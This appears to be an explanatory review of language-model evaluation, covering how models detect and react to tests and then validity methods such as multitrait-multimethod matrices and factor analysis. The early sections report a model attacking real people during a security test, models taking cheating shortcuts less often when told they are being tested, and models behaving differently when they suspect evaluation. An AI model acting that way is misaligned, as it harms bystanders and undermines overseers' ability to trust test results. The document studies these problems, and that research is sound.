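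A model can also be wrong to suspect that it is being tested, sometimes with serious consequences. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief can't fully explain the attacks, because the model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

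### From noticing to acting differently

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure the connection between suspicion and behaviour. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge model decided whether awareness of the test was linked to something the model chose to do. The judge found such a link in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, this doesn't show what the model would have done without the awareness, or whether the awareness made its behaviour better or worse.

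Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would not settle this either. A suspicious-looking request might make a model both more likely to mention a test and more likely to refuse. Mentions and refusals would then be correlated even if the belief that it was being tested had no effect on whether the model refused. Researchers need to change that belief while keeping the task the same.

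Researchers can check whether knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour by adding a sentence to the prompt that says it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat by taking a shortcut, and did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt included the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they cover a single environment. The line also reveals that the test is about behaviour, so knowing about the test may not explain the whole drop.

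Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated the effect of knowing about a test from the effect of knowing its purpose. They studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, raising its success rate when the stated purpose was correct and lowering it when the purpose was wrong. So at least for these agents, what they guess a test measures seems to matter more than whether they recognize it as a test. A version of peralice's line about a benchmark that measures speed would show whether the same is true of Fable 5.2.

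Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave well only when someone is checking. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test, which fits the experiment. The real decisions were not identical to the test ones, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

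Telling a model "this is not a test" can also backfire, because real users seldom say so and the model may become more suspicious. Researchers can check by asking the model afterwards what it believed, or they can change the model's activations instead of the prompt. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing an internal feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result for another Claude model. Random changes had much smaller effects in that experiment, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result.

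These experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence that awareness of a test improves behaviour. But a feature for suspicious content probably affects more than test awareness. Suppressing it might lead a model to help with a fraud because the model no longer detects the fraud, regardless of whether it detects a test. Researchers could check by suppressing the same feature on harmful requests that the model already treats as real. If misbehaviour increased by the same amount there, the loss of test awareness would not be the explanation.

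Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and seeing how a new model responds. This should work well for estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. It is less useful for finding out why, because real conversations don't come in controlled sets like the four prompts that differ only in what Sally saw.

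## Do different probes of one capacity agree?

Any single probe can have a fault that its author missed, so one check is to measure the same capacity with a probe built differently. A model that reasons well about beliefs should do well both at predicting where Sally will look and at choosing which teammate to tell that an object has moved. Psychologists call such agreement convergent evidence. They also look for discriminant evidence: probes of different capacities should agree less. If a belief probe ranks models in the same order as a spelling test, the ranking gives no particular reason to think the probe measures reasoning about beliefs.

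### Two capacities in two formats

Campbell and Fiske (1959) explained how to collect both kinds of evidence at once in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They pointed out that a test score depends on both the attribute being measured and the method of measuring it, so researchers should measure at least two attributes by at least two methods and correlate all the results. The table applies their design to language models, with invented correlations across a set of models. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, meaning how well each probe correlates with a repeat of itself.

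| | Beliefs, listed options | Beliefs, free answer | Analogies, listed options | Analogies, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs, listed options** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Beliefs, free answer** | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| **Analogies, listed options** | 0.70 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| **Analogies, free answer** | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.90) |

Scores on the two belief probes correlate at 0.35, above the 0.20 between probes that share neither a capacity nor a format, which is some convergent evidence. But probes that share only a format correlate at 0.70, so in this example the format affects the scores more than the capacity does. This could happen if some models strongly prefer the option labelled A, which would lower their scores on every test with listed options.

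A researcher who had never tried free answers might write a second belief probe with listed options, find that it correlates 0.75 with the first, and report strong agreement. Nearly all of that agreement could come from the two probes sharing a format.

Campbell and Fiske found that this was common in psychology. In a 1937 study of animals, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as each measure's correlation with its own repeat (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger measured on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus, so the wheel scores probably reflected something about running in wheels as well as hunger.

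They also described a test that failed for lack of discriminant evidence. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test included subtests on remembering faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states. These three subtests had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness. The scores did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

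### Why size makes everything agree

Language models differ enormously in size, and larger ones tend to do better on almost everything. Suppose two probes each correlate 0.90 with the logarithm of model size and 0.81 with each other. Size alone would produce that 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90), so even a correlation this high need not be convergent evidence. The partial correlation, which removes the effect of size, is zero. If the probes correlated 0.90 with each other, the partial correlation would be about 0.47.

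A belief probe and a spelling test could also have a correlation of 0.81 if a third factor affected both scores. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of mixed ages because both increase with age.

A partial correlation of zero after controlling for model size doesn't prove that the probes have no capacity in common. Larger models may do better on both probes because they are better at reasoning about beliefs, and controlling for size would then also remove the effect of that capacity. We can't determine this from the correlations alone, so high agreement across models of very different sizes is weak evidence for or against a shared capacity.

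### Latent factors

Psychologists often summarise a large table of correlations with a latent factor model, which assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, produce the scores on many tests. With two factors, the equation is

score = a₁ × factor 1 + a₂ × factor 2 + error

Each model has its own value for each factor. Each test has its own loadings, a₁ and a₂, which measure how strongly its scores depend on the factors. The error term covers everything particular to that test, such as confusing instructions.

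With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.90 should therefore correlate at 0.81, as in the example with size. The researcher names the factor by looking at the tests that load on it, because the calculation doesn't identify what the factor is. A factor named "general ability" could therefore be mostly size.

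Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance, and their correlations with the logarithm of model size were 0.70, 0.49 and 0.51 respectively. The fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models. The comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is the usual minimum.

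The language-modelling factor may also reflect a shared method. Three of the four tasks with the highest loadings on it use the same score, bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts raw text. Models trained to follow instructions did better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). A single general ability couldn't produce both results, so they are evidence that the two factors measure different things. But the two groups of tasks also differ in format, so the factors might only separate answering questions from predicting text.

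Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 language models, which they selected from 3,862 on a public leaderboard mainly by removing near-duplicates. They sorted 12 tests into four abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but this statistical model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Their final version had a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance and a smaller factor for reading and subject knowledge. The tests correlated 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. The general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters.

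Their table of correlations shows why grouping the tests into four abilities didn't work. One of the three tests of "fluid reasoning" was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. It correlated only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two, both mathematical, but 0.95 with WinoGrande, which Ilić and Gignac had classed as a reading test. HellaSwag and WinoGrande both require the model to complete a text, so the high correlation may reflect a shared format, a shared capacity or both. Burnell and colleagues had classed HellaSwag as a test of domain knowledge, so experts disagree about what it is supposed to measure.

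Newer models show the same overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on 10 benchmarks and finds one factor that explains 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. The paper concludes that many benchmarks measure the same construct, which may be true, but developers would get the same result if they improved everything at once by training on more and better data.

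A factor or principal component can help predict how models will do on new tasks even if it mostly stands for scale. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made such predictions using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation and, unlike a factor model, has no separate error term. Across 77 models from 21 families, the first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. Using scores from weaker models, they accurately predicted GPT-4's results on tasks that require a series of actions.

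### Putting size into the model

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate model size from capacities. The study used data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of results for open models, and covered 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, including following shuffled objects, detecting sarcasm and working out dates.

The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each subtask's scores from the logarithm of the parameter count, and correlated the residuals. The average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. Model size therefore explained some of the agreement between subtasks, but much of it remained. The share of variance explained by size ranged from 12% on a logic puzzle about liars to 52% on a task about humorous changes to names.

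Kearns's proposal, the structured capabilities model, adds size to the factor equation:

capability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

transformed score = a₁ × capability 1 + … + a₅ × capability 5 + error

A model's size affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its scores. Two models of the same size can still differ in a capability, because size doesn't explain all of it. Kearns transformed the scores because accuracy levels off near the guessing rate and near 100%, so a straight line fits it badly.

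The table compares three versions. RMSEA is a measure of misfit, so lower is better.

| Version | Share of explained variance for the largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, no size | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed scores, no size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Adding size made the fit slightly worse on this measure but improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances the likelihood of the data against the number of parameters the analysis estimates. The AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743, and lower is better.

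Kearns concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, and that including size reveals this. The table doesn't support the second claim. The dominant factor had already disappeared when Kearns transformed the scores, and adding size then left the shares almost unchanged. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. The better AIC shows that size helps predict scores, but it doesn't rule out a general ability.

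Size also explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three largest new factors, which is unsurprising in a model where size affects every capability. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and reasoning over several steps, each appearing at a larger size than the one before. That is a plausible reading of the loadings, but nobody specified these capabilities in advance and then tested them.

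### Predicting a task the model hasn't seen

If the factors are real capabilities, they should help to predict performance on new tasks. Kearns tested this as follows:

1. Leave out one of the 19 subtasks and estimate every model's capabilities from the other 18.
2. Using the models in the bottom 80% on the omitted subtask, work out how its scores depend on those capabilities.
3. Predict the scores of the top 20%.
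4. Repeat for each subtask, and compare the errors with those from Ruan and colleagues' method and from size alone.

The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method, both of which used the other subtasks, compared with 3.56 for size alone. This is useful convergent evidence because it shows that scores on one task contain information about another task that the parameter count doesn't.

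The evidence that Kearns's method beats Ruan and colleagues' is weak. Kearns's method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win at least 12 about 36% of the time. The difference in average error was not significant either (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

### Old models and a rough measure of size

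The results cover only older open models because the leaderboard closed in March 2025, when its maintainers decided that its tests no longer captured models' progress in reasoning and acting as agents. All 19 subtasks were multiple choice, and the software took the letter with the highest probability as the answer, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning. With only one format, Kearns couldn't use Campbell and Fiske's design to separate the capabilities from a general skill at choosing letters.

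The 4,395 models are also far from independent. Kearns removed only models with missing results, so popular models with hundreds of modified copies count hundreds of times. Ilić and Gignac removed about 85% of their models because so many were slight variations on others.

Parameter count is a rough measure of scale because it leaves out how much text a model was trained on. Two 7-billion-parameter models count as the same size even if one was trained on ten times as much text. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a model family, the first component closely followed the logarithm of training compute, which depends on both parameters and data. But families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

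Controlling for a noisy measure of model size removes only part of the correlation that scale produces. In the earlier example, the true partial correlation was zero, but if the measure of size had a reliability of 0.80, the calculated value would be 0.46, close to the 0.48 that Kearns found. Two probes that share nothing except scale can therefore still show a leftover correlation this large. The two numbers come from different situations, so their closeness doesn't show that scale explains all the remaining agreement.

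### When probes disagree

Low agreement can also mislead, because probes with the same label may measure different things. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, reviewed 24 probes of gender bias and sorted them into three levels:

| Level | Example | What some earlier studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | Match "surgeon" and "nurse" with a man's or a woman's name | Strong bias |
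| Decisions in a set task | Guess a person's gender from their occupation | Not part of the comparison |
| Realistic use | Judge whether a résumé suits a job | Little or no bias |

A model can associate surgeons with men and still rate equally good résumés equally, much as a person can know a stereotype without acting on it. Someone who tested only the associations might report that the model has a gender bias, while someone who tested only the résumé ratings might report that it doesn't, and both claims would be broader than the evidence.

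Morehouse and colleagues recommend matching the probe to the claim. They cite the principle from attitude research that a measure predicts behaviour better when the two are equally specific. In one study, people's implicit attitudes towards Afrocentric hair predicted their responses to a case of hair discrimination better than their general attitudes towards Black people did. A company that wants to screen job applicants with a model should likewise test it on applications, since the model's word associations may not predict its hiring decisions well.

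This explanation, like one that blames a failure on task demands, is useful only if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Morehouse and colleagues predict that probes at the same level will correlate more strongly than probes at different levels, and that results on realistic tasks will vary most between models, because developers differ in how they train models to avoid bias. Researchers could test both predictions by running all the probes on the same models.

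The word "belief" may cover a similar mixture. In the text game described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 always identified its teammate's false belief but often chose the wrong action when it couldn't write a reasoning trace. These results conflict only if both probes are meant to measure one broad capacity, rather than the separate abilities to state a belief and to act on one.

### A pattern across models and the inside of one

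Burnell and colleagues suggest that because three factors explain so much of the variance, different models "might share a common underlying cognitive structure". That doesn't follow from correlations across models. More expensive cars tend to have both stronger engines and better brakes, so engine power and braking correlate across cars, even though engines and brakes are separate parts. Similarly, a developer might improve a model's arithmetic and reading together by adding training data, even if the model uses different mechanisms for the two.

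Conversely, a factor analysis can't detect a mechanism that works equally well in every model, however important, because it produces no differences between the models.

The correlation across models doesn't show whether any one model gets the same stories right in both formats. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on 100 belief stories with listed options, and get the same scores when they answer freely. The correlation is 1, even though the middle model could have gotten the same 70 stories right in both formats, or only about 49 if its successes in the two formats are unrelated.

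Comparing answers story by story within one model also removes model size as a confound. Story difficulty then becomes the main confound, since a long or confusing story could make the model fail in both formats. The earlier comparison of grammar questions with sentence probabilities, which was made item by item within one model, found only weak agreement.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by disabling the components a model uses to say what Sally believes, then checking whether it also gets worse at acting on her belief while its arithmetic stays the same. This is worth doing because, in the attention-head experiments on false-belief stories, one model used many of the same heads for beliefs and for lists in Python, two tasks that a psychologist would probably have assigned to different abilities.
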